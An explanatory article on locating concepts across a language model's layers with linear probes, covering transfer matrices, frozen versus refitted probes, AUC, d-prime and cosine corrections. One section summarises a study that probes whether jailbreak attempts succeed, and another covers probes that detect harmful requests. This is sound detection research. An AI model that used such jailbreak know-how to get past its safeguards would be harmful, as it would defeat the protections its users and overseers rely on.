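# Locating a concept across a language model's layers with linear probes: how the layer of fitting changes the answer

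## Probes, the residual stream and three meanings of location

A linear probe is a small classifier fitted to a neural network's internal activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes between input and output. The probe uses a weighted sum of the numbers in a list to predict a label, such as whether a sentence is true or false. If the predictions are accurate on new sentences, the activations contain information about the label that a weighted sum can extract. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, called the probe's axis, and each list's position along that axis is its score for the concept.

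A language model computes its activations in stages called layers, and each probe is fitted to the activations of one layer. But people use probes to make claims about all of a model's layers, such as that a concept appears at one layer, peaks at another and fades afterwards. Fitting the probe at a different layer can change these conclusions.

Probing layer by layer goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* fitted a separate linear classifier at each layer of networks that sort photographs into categories. In one such network, ResNet-50, the probes' error on validation images fell almost continuously, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last point measured. Each layer is computed from the one before it, so later layers cannot hold more information about the image. The error fell because the information became easier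 for a linear classifier to use. A low probe score can therefore mean that the information is present in a form that a linear probe cannot easily use.

Their networks were also trained on the same labels that the probes predicted. A language model is trained to predict the next token, so truth, or any other concept, need not become steadily easier for a probe to read in layers closer to the output.

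### The residual stream

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the standard architecture, keeps a vector called the residual stream for each token position, and each layer adds its output to this vector. The vector has around a thousand entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

The additions come from a stack of blocks, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between token positions. The feed-forward network, or FFN, processes each position separately. Each sublayer computes a vector from the stream and adds it back, and the added vector is that sublayer's write. Let h(b) be the stream after block b, a(b) the attention write and f(b) the FFN write. Then

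h(b) = h(b − 1) + a(b) + f(b)

and "layer b" means h(b) unless something else is stated.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and every write so far. A write stays in the stream until a later sublayer adds something that cancels it, so a concept that is readable at layer 20 may have been written at layer 5, with no relevant change in between. They also point out that the stream has no privileged set of coordinates, since rotating it along with every weight matrix that touches it would leave the model's behavior exactly the same. There is therefore no general reason to expect single entries of the vector to have meaning, and researchers use probes to look for directions instead.

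The equation is easy to check on a real model. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, compared the sum of the two recorded writes with the actual change in the stream and found a median relative error of about one part in ten million. Gemma-2 rescales each sublayer's output before adding it, so recording at the usual place gave an error of 0.94. Recording after the rescaling fixed this. The preprint supplies much of the evidence on truth directions discussed here, but it has a single author and covers fourteen models of roughly half a billion to three billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

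### Fitting an axis

Fitting a probe requires examples with and without the concept. These can be unpaired labelled sentences or minimal pairs, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Subtracting the model's state for one sentence in a pair from its state for the other cancels most of the effect of their shared topic and wording.

Vicidomini read the stream at the last token and ended every sentence with a full stop, so that both members of a pair finished on the same token. Without the full stop, the axis scored slightly above chance on the starting vectors, before any block had computed anything, because it partly separated the words "star" and "planet".

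There are three common ways to get a direction from the states. The simplest is the difference of class means, which is the average state of the true sentences minus the average state of the false ones.

Logistic regression instead finds the weights that make the observed labels most probable. Because it is fitted to classify, its direction can differ from the concept's, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth*. Suppose, in two dimensions, that truth moves a state one step along (1, 0) and falsehood moves it one step the other way, while an unrelated feature moves states by widely varying amounts along (0.6, 0.8). The difference of means points along the truth direction, (1, 0), but scores along that direction also pick up the unrelated feature. Scores along (0.8, −0.6) don't, so they separate the classes more cleanly, and logistic regression favors that direction even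 though it is about 37 degrees away from truth. The result is a better classifier but a worse estimate of which direction carries truth. In experiments on the LLaMA-2 models, Marks and Tegmark found that the difference of means classified about as well as logistic regression and identified directions with more influence on the model's output.

The remaining method needs pairs of true and false states. It subtracts the false state from the true one in each pair, stacks the differences as the rows of a matrix, and takes the leading singular direction, the direction along which the differences have the largest total squared length. Swapping the labels within a pair flips the sign of one row, and squaring removes the sign. The labels therefore determine only which end of the axis counts as "true", as Vicidomini proves in a lemma.

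The method's drawback is that it returns whatever differs most within the pairs, which may not be the concept. When Vicidomini mixed ordinary and negated statements, the leading direction aligned almost perfectly with the difference between affirmation and negation, and hardly at all with truth.

### Scoring it

Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the models in Vicidomini's set, has a residual stream with 1,536 dimensions. In a space that large, a linear probe can separate 500 points in general position under any labelling, even a random one. A probe's score is therefore meaningful only on held-out data, which are sentences not used to fit it. With 250 pairs, one might fit on 200, test on the other 50, and repeat with a different 50 until every pair has been tested. Both sentences in a pair have to stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise the topic they share would appear in both the fitting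 and the test data.

Probes are usually evaluated by AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If two true sentences score 3 and 2 and two false ones score 2.5 and 1, the true sentence scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5, and a value well below that indicates that the axis still separates the classes but ranks them in reverse. An axis that Vicidomini fitted on affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones.

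Unlike AUC, d-prime keeps increasing as the classes move further apart after they stop overlapping. It is the mean of the true examples along the axis minus the mean of the false examples, divided by their pooled standard deviation. For example, means of 2 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 give a d-prime of 2. A negative d-prime means that the true examples lie on the false side. For two bell curves of equal width, a d-prime of 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76.

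Cosine similarity compares two directions without using test sentences. It is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. A fairly low cosine does not show that either probe is wrong. In the two-dimensional case above, the two axes have a cosine of 0.8 and both can classify.

A single axis also misses some of the information in the model's states. On 250 pairs from CounterFact, a standard collection of factual statements, the leading singular direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached an AUC of 0.792, compared with 0.854 for a logistic probe on the same states.

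### Where a concept can be read, where it is written, where it is used

"Where does the model represent truth?" can mean three things: at which layers a probe can read the concept, which sublayers write it into the residual stream, or from what point later computation uses it to produce the output. The answers can be dozens of layers apart, and a probe directly shows only where the concept can be read.

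The common procedure is to fit a probe at every layer and report the best one. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, objects that this conflates where a concept is stored with where a probe can best recover it, since the peak may fall where the example sentences differ most in surface form. Each layer also contains several places to probe. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran over 54,000 probing evaluations on nine language models and found that the best place was never the residual stream after a block. For eight of the nine models, it was the normalisation step just before the FFN, usually somewhat past the middle of the model. They were looking for features that classify text well, not trying to locate a concept, but their result shows that a layer number alone doesn't fully specify where a concept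 is most readable.

We can analyse exactly where a concept is written, because the residual stream is a sum. The score of h(b) along the axis v equals the score of the starting vector plus the scores of all the writes up to block b. The gap between true and false sentences splits in the same way, so we can list how much each sublayer contributed to it. A probe measures only the total, so it doesn't show these separate contributions.

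Showing where a model uses a concept is harder, because it requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark used one called activation patching. They ran a model on the statement that Toronto is in Canada, stored the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and copied it into a run on the statement that Chicago is in Canada. If the model's output moves from "false" towards "true", later computation depends on the residual stream at that layer and position.

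*Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) uses both probes and patching to study how Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, represents its conversation partner's expertise on a four-level scale. Probes read expertise best at layer 8, with an accuracy of 0.79 against a chance level of 0.25, and were close to chance by layer 40. Patching in the difference between two levels of expertise at layer 8 had an effect of only 0.01 on a readout at the last layer, on a scale where 1 is complete transfer. At layer 36 the effect was 0.86. Probes alone would therefore have suggested looking for the model's use of expertise too early in the network. The exact layers deserve little trust, since the study covered one model and 28 synthetic dialogues, and the late readout was itself a probe.

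*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) provides a cleaner but much more artificial case, using small models that process strings of nested brackets. Probes could decode the nesting depth, the distance to the matching bracket and the identity of the most recent unclosed bracket. Performance was affected only when the experimenters interfered with the last of these.

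### The same model from different frames

The measured contribution of each write depends on the axis v. If a write differs between true and false sentences by (1, −1), the same write counts as +1 for truth along the axis (1, 0) and as −1 along (0, 1). A frame is an axis, taken from a stated place in the model, that we use to measure other activations or writes.

Vicidomini fitted a truth axis at the block where truth was most readable and measured each FFN write against it. A prediction recorded in advance said that the FFN would write towards truth at that peak block and against truth in the next one, and this happened in thirteen of the fourteen models. When Vicidomini refitted the axis at other blocks to check the method, the reversal moved with the fitting block, so the original result does not establish where in the network the FFN begins to erode truth.

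| Model | Axis fitted after block | d-prime of the FFN write in that block | d-prime of the FFN write in the next block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13 | +0.61 | −0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15 | +0.57 | −0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17 | +0.52 | −0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7 | +0.37 | −0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | +0.49 | −1.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11 | +0.57 | −1.39 |

In the first row, the FFN's contribution along the truth axis in Qwen2.5-1.5B turns negative at block 14, while in the third row it does so at block 18, even though the weights and sentences are the same. Part of the positive column is absorption, the bias that arises when the data used to fit an axis already contain the component measured against it. The pattern also doesn't hold in every model. Phi-2, whose attention and FFN sublayers work in parallel, is the only model that did not fit the original prediction, and it shows no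 positive phase. The larger of two models that route each token to a few specialised FFNs reversed weakly along the axis fitted at its peak block, but not along axes fitted at three nearby blocks.

The layer of fitting also matters when a probe scores the whole residual stream instead of single writes. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports fitting probes for a model's preferences at each layer and testing them at the others. Early probes predicted poorly on late activations, and late probes on early ones. An early probe applied unchanged at every layer would therefore suggest that a preference fades with depth, while a late probe would suggest that it emerges only in the later layers. A probe refitted at each layer might show neither pattern.

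Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, argue that the same feature may be represented differently at different layers, and they learn a separate translation for each layer to correct for this. If they are right, some of the apparent change in a concept's direction between early and late layers comes from a change in coordinates rather than in the concept itself, and any other concept read across the same layers could appear to change direction too.

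## Testing one frozen probe at every layer against a probe refitted at each

Researchers can fit a probe at every layer, test each probe at every layer, and arrange the scores in a table called a transfer matrix. This way, they don't have to choose in advance between one axis for the whole model and a new axis for each layer. The table includes scores for frozen probes, each fitted at one layer and applied unchanged at the others, and for refitted probes, each tested at the layer where it was fitted. A low frozen score has several possible explanations, and researchers can rule some of them out by checking the refitted score at the same layer.

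### Filling the matrix

One pass of a sentence through the model produces the residual stream at every layer, so the matrix takes little more computation than an ordinary layer-by-layer curve. As before, we split 250 true-false pairs into 200 for fitting and 50 for testing. In a model with 28 layers, we fit one probe at each layer and score it on the held-out pairs at every layer, which gives 784 scores. We then average the matrices from the five splits.

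The held-out pairs have to be the same at every layer. A sentence's state at layer 11 is its state at layer 10 plus the outputs of layer 11's attention and MLP blocks, so testing a layer-10 probe at layer 11 on a sentence from its fitting set comes close to testing it on its own training data. When groups of pairs share material, the split has to keep each group together. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) held out all the safe and unsafe prompts of a type together because they contain the same alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?".

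Freezing a probe also means freezing its preprocessing. Many probes first subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation. If we recompute these statistics at the test layer, the probe's axis changes in the original coordinates, so we are no longer testing the same probe.

In a grid of probe scores, each row is a fitting layer and each column a test layer, so a row shows one frozen probe tested at every layer. The diagonal holds the refitted probes' scores, which is the curve that most papers plot. Scores in the same column come from the same activations and differ only in the probe's direction. The natural comparison for a frozen probe's score is therefore the diagonal score in its column, which measures how well a refitted linear probe can read the concept at that layer. Comparing it with the same probe's score at the layer where it was fitted mixes a change in the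 concept's direction with a change in how readable the concept is.

Some papers swap rows and columns, which affects how to read an asymmetry in a plot. *The Neural Representation of a Repeated Standard Stimulus in Dyslexia*, for example, puts training time on the horizontal axis, where others put testing time.

The two scores in a column come from the same sentences, so their sampling errors tend to be correlated. Resampling the held-out pairs with replacement and recomputing the difference between the scores each time gives a more useful interval than two separate error bars.

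### The same matrix in neuroscience

The papers just mentioned plot times because the method comes from research on the brain. *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) described training a classifier on brain recordings from one moment after a stimulus and testing it at every other moment. In its simulations, one process that stays active, a chain of brief processes, and a process that stops and later returns can all produce the same diagonal, but the full matrix distinguishes them. The lasting process gives a square block of high scores, the chain gives a narrow band along the diagonal, and the returning process adds patches of high scores away from it.

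Real recordings contain both squares and bands. King and Dehaene describe an experiment in which people heard four identical sounds and then a fifth that either matched or didn't. Classifiers could detect a mismatch from roughly 100 to 400 milliseconds after the fifth sound, but each worked only close to its training time, which gave a band. Rare melodies produced a later response, which gave a square.

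When two classifiers each work at the time they were trained on but fail at the other's, neuroscientists usually infer that different patterns of activity carry the information. *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing* draws this conclusion about two peaks, around 120 and 200 milliseconds, in a classifier's ability to tell objects apart. *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* describes the stronger inference that different populations of neurons are active. The scores alone can't establish this stronger claim. With two neurons, the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so a classifier for one is at chance on the other, even though both patterns use both neurons. Likewise, a probe's failure to transfer between layers doesn't show that a concept has moved to different entries of the residual stream.

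*Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* compares how long the average classifier keeps working at time points other than the one it was trained on with how long classifiers trained and tested at the same time point stay above chance. The same comparison can be made across layers. If refitted probes can decode a concept at 20 layers, but the average frozen probe works at only six, the readable direction is changing with depth.

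We should read these borrowed shapes differently in a language model, because a write stays in the residual stream until a later write cancels it. A broad block is therefore roughly what we should expect by default, and a narrow diagonal needs more explaining.

### Why accuracy can collapse when AUC doesn't

King and Dehaene recommend AUC rather than accuracy for off-diagonal tests, because a transferred classifier may put every example in the same class. This can happen even when the concept's direction and strength haven't changed.

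Suppose that true sentences average +1 along the probe's axis and false ones −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the probe labels anything above 0 as true. Its accuracy is 84% and its AUC is 0.921. If later blocks add the same vector to every sentence and this raises every score by 4, the averages become 5 and 3. The probe then labels almost everything as true, and its accuracy falls to 50%. The AUC doesn't change, because adding a constant doesn't affect which of two sentences scores higher. Moving the threshold from 0 to 4 would restore the original accuracy.

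Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, applied King and Dehaene's method to three language models tuned on Greek, in which a clause can put its subject or its verb first. They trained a probe on layers 20 to 31 to tell the two orders apart and tested it on earlier layers, where it labelled 99.3% of the verb-first sentences as subject-first. They take this as evidence that late layers recode word order towards the standard form. However, the probe also labelled 98.0% of the subject-first sentences as subject-first, so its accuracy was 49.3%. A misplaced threshold would produce this pattern. If the two classes had swapped sides, the probe would also have mislabelled most of the subject-first sentences.

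The better evidence for a reversal is that AUC was also significantly below chance across a run of early layers, and that the probe's weights changed sign around layer 22. It is hard to say what this implies about directions in the residual stream, because the probe's input was four summary statistics for each sentence (mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis) rather than the stream itself, and its training layers lie on both sides of the sign change.

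AUC is the right score for questions about the axis. Anyone using a frozen probe as a detector should also report accuracy, because a detector needs a threshold and the threshold may not transfer between layers.

### Four changes that can look alike

Even with AUC, a frozen probe can give the same score for quite different reasons. Let δ be the average true state minus the average false state at the test layer, and let v be the probe's axis, scaled to length 1. If states scatter around their class averages with standard deviation σ in every direction, then

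d-prime = (v · δ) / σ = |δ| cos θ / σ

AUC = Φ(d-prime / √2)

where θ is the angle between v and δ, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The √2 is there because AUC compares two random scores, and the difference between two scores has twice the variance of one. A frozen score therefore depends on the length of the class difference, its angle to the old axis, and the scatter. For a refitted probe the angle is zero, apart from errors in fitting.

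*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives the same dependence on angle for a probe trained to tell squares from circles among red shapes and then tested on blue ones. If the square-circle direction for blue shapes is perpendicular to the direction for red shapes, the probe doesn't separate blue squares from blue circles at all. If it points the opposite way, the probe ranks them in reverse.

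Say that the class difference is (2, 0) at the fitting layer, with σ equal to 1. The axis is (1, 0), d-prime is 2 and AUC is 0.921. Four things might have happened by some later layer:

| Change by the later layer | Class difference | σ | Frozen AUC | Refitted AUC | Cosine between old and new axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The difference turns | (1, 1.732) | 1 | 0.760 | 0.921 | 0.5 |
| The difference shrinks | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 1 |
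| Writes add to the difference | (2, 3.464) | 1 | 0.921 | 0.998 | 0.5 |
| The noise doubles | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 1 |

With the frozen probe alone, the concept would seem to fade in the same way after the turn, the shrinkage and the doubling of noise. It would seem unchanged after the addition, even though the classes are now twice as far apart. Refitting distinguishes the turn from the other two apparent fades, because a new probe reads the concept as well as before. After the shrinkage or the extra noise, a new probe does no better than the frozen one, so the loss is decay in the strict sense.

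Cosine doesn't settle the matter by itself either. It is 0.5 after both the turn and the addition, and both count as rotation, because the direction that separates the classes has changed. But the turn requires later sublayers to remove half of the original class difference, while the addition leaves all of it in place. The frozen score distinguishes them, at 0.760 and 0.921. (Cosines between real axes also contain estimation noise, which the example leaves out.)

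The shrinkage and the extra noise give identical results in the last three columns. To tell them apart, we need to measure the gap between the class averages and the spread within each class separately. Even then, the two cases may differ only in scale, because doubling every state in the shrinkage case produces the noise case exactly. The size of the residual stream can vary from layer to layer, so we also need the typical length of the vectors to interpret the gap or the spread.

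The frozen probe's AUC can also fall below 0.5 if the class difference turns far enough. With a turn of 120 degrees, to (−1, 1.732), it would be 0.240, and a refitted probe's would be 0.921.

In a real model, several of these changes can happen at once. We can split their combined effect on d-prime into two factors. Suppose a probe's d-prime is 2 at its own layer and 0.75 at a later one, where a refitted probe reaches 1.5. Readability has fallen to 75% of its original level, and the old axis captures 50% of what remains. Multiplying these gives 37.5%, the fraction of its original d-prime that the frozen probe retains. The second factor equals the cosine between the old and refitted axes only when the noise is the same in every direction.

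Real activations don't satisfy that condition. Tsatsos's results give some idea of how much this matters, although he transferred probes between versions of a model instead of between layers. He fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied each one unchanged to a reasoning model and a chat model trained from that base. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. For the reasoning models, the cosine of that angle predicts that a transferred probe would keep 82% to 86% of the new model's class separation. The probes kept 88% to 98%. These results come from one author and 450 prompts, but they suggest that an angle can overstate how much a frozen probe loses.

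The change in AUC was smaller still, ranging from −0.011 to +0.027 across all eight pairs of models on the prompt set that supplied the training data. This may be partly because AUC is already close to its maximum when classes are far apart. Under the cosine rule, a turn of 30 degrees reduces d-prime by 13%, whatever its starting value. That lowers AUC from 0.921 to 0.890 if d-prime starts at 2, but only from 0.998 to 0.993 if it starts at 4. Reporting d-prime alongside AUC avoids mistaking an AUC near its maximum for evidence of a stable direction.

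### Early and late families of preference probes

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* contains one of the fuller matrices for a language model. Gilg and his co-authors had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and used the choices to compute a utility for each task, a measure of how strongly the model tends to pick it. They fitted linear probes at 20 layers, from 3% to 95% of the model's depth, to predict these utilities. Because utilities are continuous, the score in each cell is the correlation between predicted and measured utilities on held-out tasks. Like AUC, a correlation is unaffected by a constant shift in the predictions.

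When each probe is tested at the layer where it was fitted, the correlation is already about 0.6 at layer 2. It rises smoothly to a plateau between layers 26 and 35, with a peak of 0.825 at layer 32 for probes that read the token closing the user's message, and then declines slowly. This curve does not show that the probes' axes fall into two families, one from layer 2 to layer 17 and one from layer 29 to layer 59. Axes in the late family have cosines of at least 0.5 with one another, and at least 0.8 between neighbours, while the early axes are close to perpendicular to the late ones. The poor transfer between early and late layers follows the same division. From about layer 26 onwards, a probe fitted at any layer predicts almost as well at the other layers in that range as at its own.

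The paper concludes that the preference vector is a single axis that is stable across most of the network. The transfer matrix supports this for a little over half of the layers. It doesn't show that the early probes detect the same thing along a different direction. Probes on a separate text encoder, which represents only the task's content, also predict the utilities, though less well. Early probes might therefore rely mostly on a task's subject matter, and late ones on something closer to the model's valuation of it. Both properties correlate with the labels, and a transfer matrix can't distinguish one concept whose direction changes across layers from two concepts, one of which replaces the other in later layers.

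Probes with a cosine of only 0.5 transfer with so little loss probably because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose that states have two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The axes (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have a cosine of −0.28, but their scores correlate at 0.97 because the high-variance coordinate dominates both. Gilg and his co-authors warn about this in a comparison of probes for seven personas at layer 32. The axes had an average cosine of 0.09, yet a probe for one persona predicted another's utilities with an average correlation of about 0.44. So cosines and transfer scores are not interchangeable, and a low cosine is weak evidence that two probes read different features.

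### When transfer works better in one direction

In an earlier matrix, from *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), probes did clearly better on layers deeper than their own than on earlier ones. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts, prompts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request, using 35 attack methods. In five models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters, they fitted probes on the last token of each prompt to predict whether the attempt would succeed. Successes made up half of the data, and a random 20% served as the test set. Probes transferred well to nearby layers and less well with distance.

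This might suggest that later layers keep the early representation and build on it. But the refitted probes also became somewhat more accurate with depth, and that alone can create the asymmetry. The two-dimensional example shows how:

| From the early layer to the late layer | Refitted, early | Early probe at late layer | Late probe at early layer | Refitted, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The difference grows: (1, 0) to (2, 0) | 0.760 | 0.921 | 0.760 | 0.921 |
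| Writes add to it: (2, 0) to (2, 3.464) | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.760 | 0.998 |
| It turns: (2, 0) to (1, 1.732) | 0.921 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.921 |

When the difference grows, the early and late axes are identical, but transfer still looks better towards the late layer because every probe does better there. The addition produces the same raw asymmetry. The two cases can be told apart by comparing the early probe with the refitted one at the late layer. They match after the growth, but after the addition the early probe scores 0.921 against the refitted probe's 0.998.

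With equal noise in all directions and no fitting error, dividing each frozen d-prime by the refitted one in its column removes the asymmetry, because the angle between two axes is the same both ways. In the addition case, the share is one half both ways. Any asymmetry that remains after this division comes from fitting error or from noise that differs between directions. Fitting error may well counteract the pattern that Kirch and colleagues found. In King and Dehaene's simulations, a classifier trained on clean data and tested on noisy data does better than one trained on noisy data and tested on clean data. If the signal strengthens with depth, this would favour transfer from deep layers to shallow ones.

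Two features of the jailbreak study limit what its matrices can show. The scores are accuracies, so a shifted mean could explain some of the failures. The test set also contained the same attack methods as the training set, so a probe that had learned to recognise particular attacks could transfer smoothly across layers without detecting anything general about jailbreak success. When Kirch and colleagues left each attack method out of training in turn, accuracy on the omitted method was often below chance.

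The tuned lens shows an asymmetry that has a more specific explanation. For each layer, it has a translator that maps the residual stream into a form the model's output step can use to predict the next token. Belrose and colleagues applied each layer's translator to every other layer of Pythia-12B. They defined the transfer penalty as the translator's prediction loss at the new layer minus its loss at its own layer. The penalties were mostly low, particularly between neighbouring layers. They were higher between layers whose activations had dissimilar covariance (the pattern of how coordinates vary together), with a rank correlation of −0.78 between penalty and similarity.

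These penalties are measured relative to the fitting layer, so they include any difference in how well the two layers can predict the next token. But penalties were also higher when translators fitted at layer 5 or later were tested on earlier layers than when transfer went the other way. Around the same depth, two coordinates with extremely high variance appear in the activations and dominate the covariance from then on. A translator fitted where those coordinates are present can come to depend on them, which earlier layers lack. The same could happen to a concept probe, even if the concept's own direction stayed fixed. Removing the outlier coordinates and refitting would show whether the asymmetry remains without them.

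## Measuring how far a concept's direction turns

A frozen probe's score depends on the strength of the concept and the noise around it as well as on the concept's direction. To measure the change in direction alone, we can fit an axis at each of two layers and take the cosine between them. With the difference of class means, the direction at layer b is

u(b) = (m₊(b) − m₋(b)) / |m₊(b) − m₋(b)|

where m₊(b) and m₋(b) are the average states of the examples with and without the concept.

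It is easy to calculate how far a concept's direction turns between layers, but the result depends on how precisely we estimate each direction, which layers we compare, what kind of probe we fit, and how we define an angle between activations.

### Rotation in 29 models

The second version of *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, August 2026) has the most extensive measurements discussed here. It covers 17 concepts, including certainty, negation, sarcasm and deception, in 29 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, for a total of 493 combinations of model and concept. For nearly every concept, Henry used 250 pairs of paragraph-length passages written by language models, and he read the residual stream at the last token.

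Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, compares directions at layers that vary from model to model. At each layer, Henry divides the distance between the class means by the spread within the classes, which gives a curve of separation against depth. The curve often has several peaks, and Henry cuts it at the low points between them into segments, which together cover the whole network. The entry-exit cosine compares the direction at a segment's first layer with the direction at its last. Each combination has 2.21 segments on average, and Henry averages the cosines within each combination before averaging across all 493.

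The mean entry-exit cosine is 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. The cosine is below 0.5 in 91.5% of the combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4%. Model averages range from 0.103 in GPT-2 to 0.489 in Qwen2.5-3B. Henry concludes that a concept's direction turns substantially while the model assembles the concept.

This is a preprint by one author, and its second version withdraws many claims from the first. The mean also changed from 0.233 in the first version, which Henry attributes to using one averaging method consistently. Weighting every segment equally would give a mean of 0.342.

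In d dimensions, the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/d, so the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size. That is 0.044 for the narrowest model in the set (512 dimensions) and 0.014 for the widest (5,120). By this standard, a cosine of 0.285 is far above chance.

However, the 1/d rule assumes that every direction is equally likely, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. If the variation at both layers were spread over effectively ten shared dimensions, two unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.32. A more realistic baseline comes from randomly swapping which passage in each pair counts as positive, using the same swaps at both layers, and recomputing the cosine many times.

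### Is 0.970 the right comparison?

Two estimates of a concept's direction from a limited number of examples would differ even if the direction stayed fixed. To measure this difference, Henry split each concept's pairs in half, estimated the direction from each half at the same layer, and took the cosine between the two estimates. This split-half agreement averaged 0.970 over seven models, ranging from 0.966 to 0.975. Henry uses it as the value the entry-exit cosine would have without rotation. The measured entry-exit cosine, 0.285, is far below it.

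But Henry measured the 0.970 at the peak layer, where the classes are furthest apart relative to their spread, so the direction is easiest to estimate. Entry layers are noisier. For example, a model's first segment begins after its first block, where the last token has had only one attention sublayer to gather information from a passage of 150 to 350 tokens. Exit layers may also be noisier than the peak, since a segment ends either at a low point of the separation curve or at the end of the network. Henry acknowledges the problem with entry layers and notes that his stored data are enough to measure their agreement, but he hasn't done so.

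An eighth model, Gemma-2-2b, reached only 0.760 even at the peak layer, although the concepts were not hard to read in this model. A high AUC doesn't guarantee a well-estimated direction. In a companion analysis that Henry cites, probes trained on one half of the pairs classified the other half with AUCs of 0.89 to 0.999, but the mean differences from the two halves had cosines of only 0.62 to 0.90. The differences between passages in a pair are spread over many more dimensions in Gemma-2-2b than in the other models, so more noise remains after averaging.

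Henry describes how agreement improves with more data by the formula

agreement = 1 / (1 + c/n)

where n is the number of pairs in each half and c measures how noisy the estimate is. The median c is about 3.3 for GPT-2 and 49 for Gemma-2-2b. With 125 pairs in each half, the formula gives 0.974 and 0.718, roughly in line with the measured values. An agreement of 0.95 requires about 19c pairs, or some 60 for GPT-2 and 930 for Gemma-2-2b.

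We can use the same formula to estimate how low the agreement might fall at the entry layers. Because c is inversely proportional to the square of the separation between the classes, halving the separation makes c four times as large. In a model where c is 3.3 at the peak, this would lower the agreement from 0.974 to about 0.90. The separation at the entry layer would have to be about a sixth of its peak value for the agreement to fall to 0.5. A drop that large could well happen in the first block of a model, but probably not at every boundary between segments.

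### Correcting for unreliable estimates

If the errors at the two layers are independent, noise shrinks the cosine by a predictable amount:

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁ × r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the agreements between independent estimates of the same direction at each layer. Suppose, for illustration, that agreement is 0.5 at the entry layer and 0.970 at the exit layer. The square root of their product is 0.70, so we would expect a cosine of at most about 0.70 even if the direction hadn't turned at all. Dividing 0.285 by 0.70 gives a corrected cosine of 0.41, or an angle of 66 degrees instead of 73. For noise to explain the whole drop to 0.285, the entry-layer agreement would have to be about 0.08.

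This correction is somewhat too strong if the 0.5 comes from split halves, because each half has only 125 pairs, while the directions in the entry-exit cosine use all 250. Under Henry's formula, doubling the number of pairs raises an agreement of r to 2r / (1 + r), so 0.5 becomes 0.67 and 0.970 becomes 0.985. The corrected cosine is then 0.35. The table shows both corrections for several hypothetical split-half agreements at the entry layer, with the exit layer's fixed at 0.970.

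| Hypothetical split-half agreement at entry | Corrected cosine, using split-half agreement directly | Corrected cosine, adjusted to the full sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.970 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.760 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The assumption of independent errors is also a problem, because Henry used the same passages at both layers. If the positive passages mention money more often than the negative ones, that difference will affect both estimates, and the residual stream can carry it from one layer to the other in much the same direction. Shared errors make the two estimates more alike than the underlying directions are.

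An extreme example shows how wrong the correction can then be. Suppose the concept's true direction is (1, 0, 0) at the first layer and (0, 1, 0) at the second, and the choice of sentences adds an error of (0, 0, 1) to both. The estimates are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.5, although the true directions are perpendicular. Signal and error are equally large, so the agreement at each layer is 0.5. The correction divides 0.5 by 0.5 and gives a cosine of 1, which would mean the direction had not turned.

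To fix this, we can estimate the entry direction from one half of the pairs and the exit direction from the other half, so that the two share no sentences. We then swap the halves and repeat, average the two cosines, and divide by the square root of the product of the split-half agreements at the two layers. Every quantity now comes from half-samples, so we no longer need to adjust for sample size. If either agreement is close to zero, the division becomes very unstable, and it is better to report that the data can't determine the angle.

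My reading of Henry's result would survive most plausible corrections: the entry and exit directions differ a lot.

 The size of the difference is much less certain.

### What the choice of layers does to the average

The entry-exit cosine also depends on where the segments begin and end. Its correlation with the number of layers a segment spans is r = −0.53, since a direction can turn further over more layers. In 113 of the 493 combinations there is only one segment, so the cosine compares the first layer with the last. Different settings for detecting peaks would change the number of segments, and therefore the mean cosine, even if the models stayed the same.

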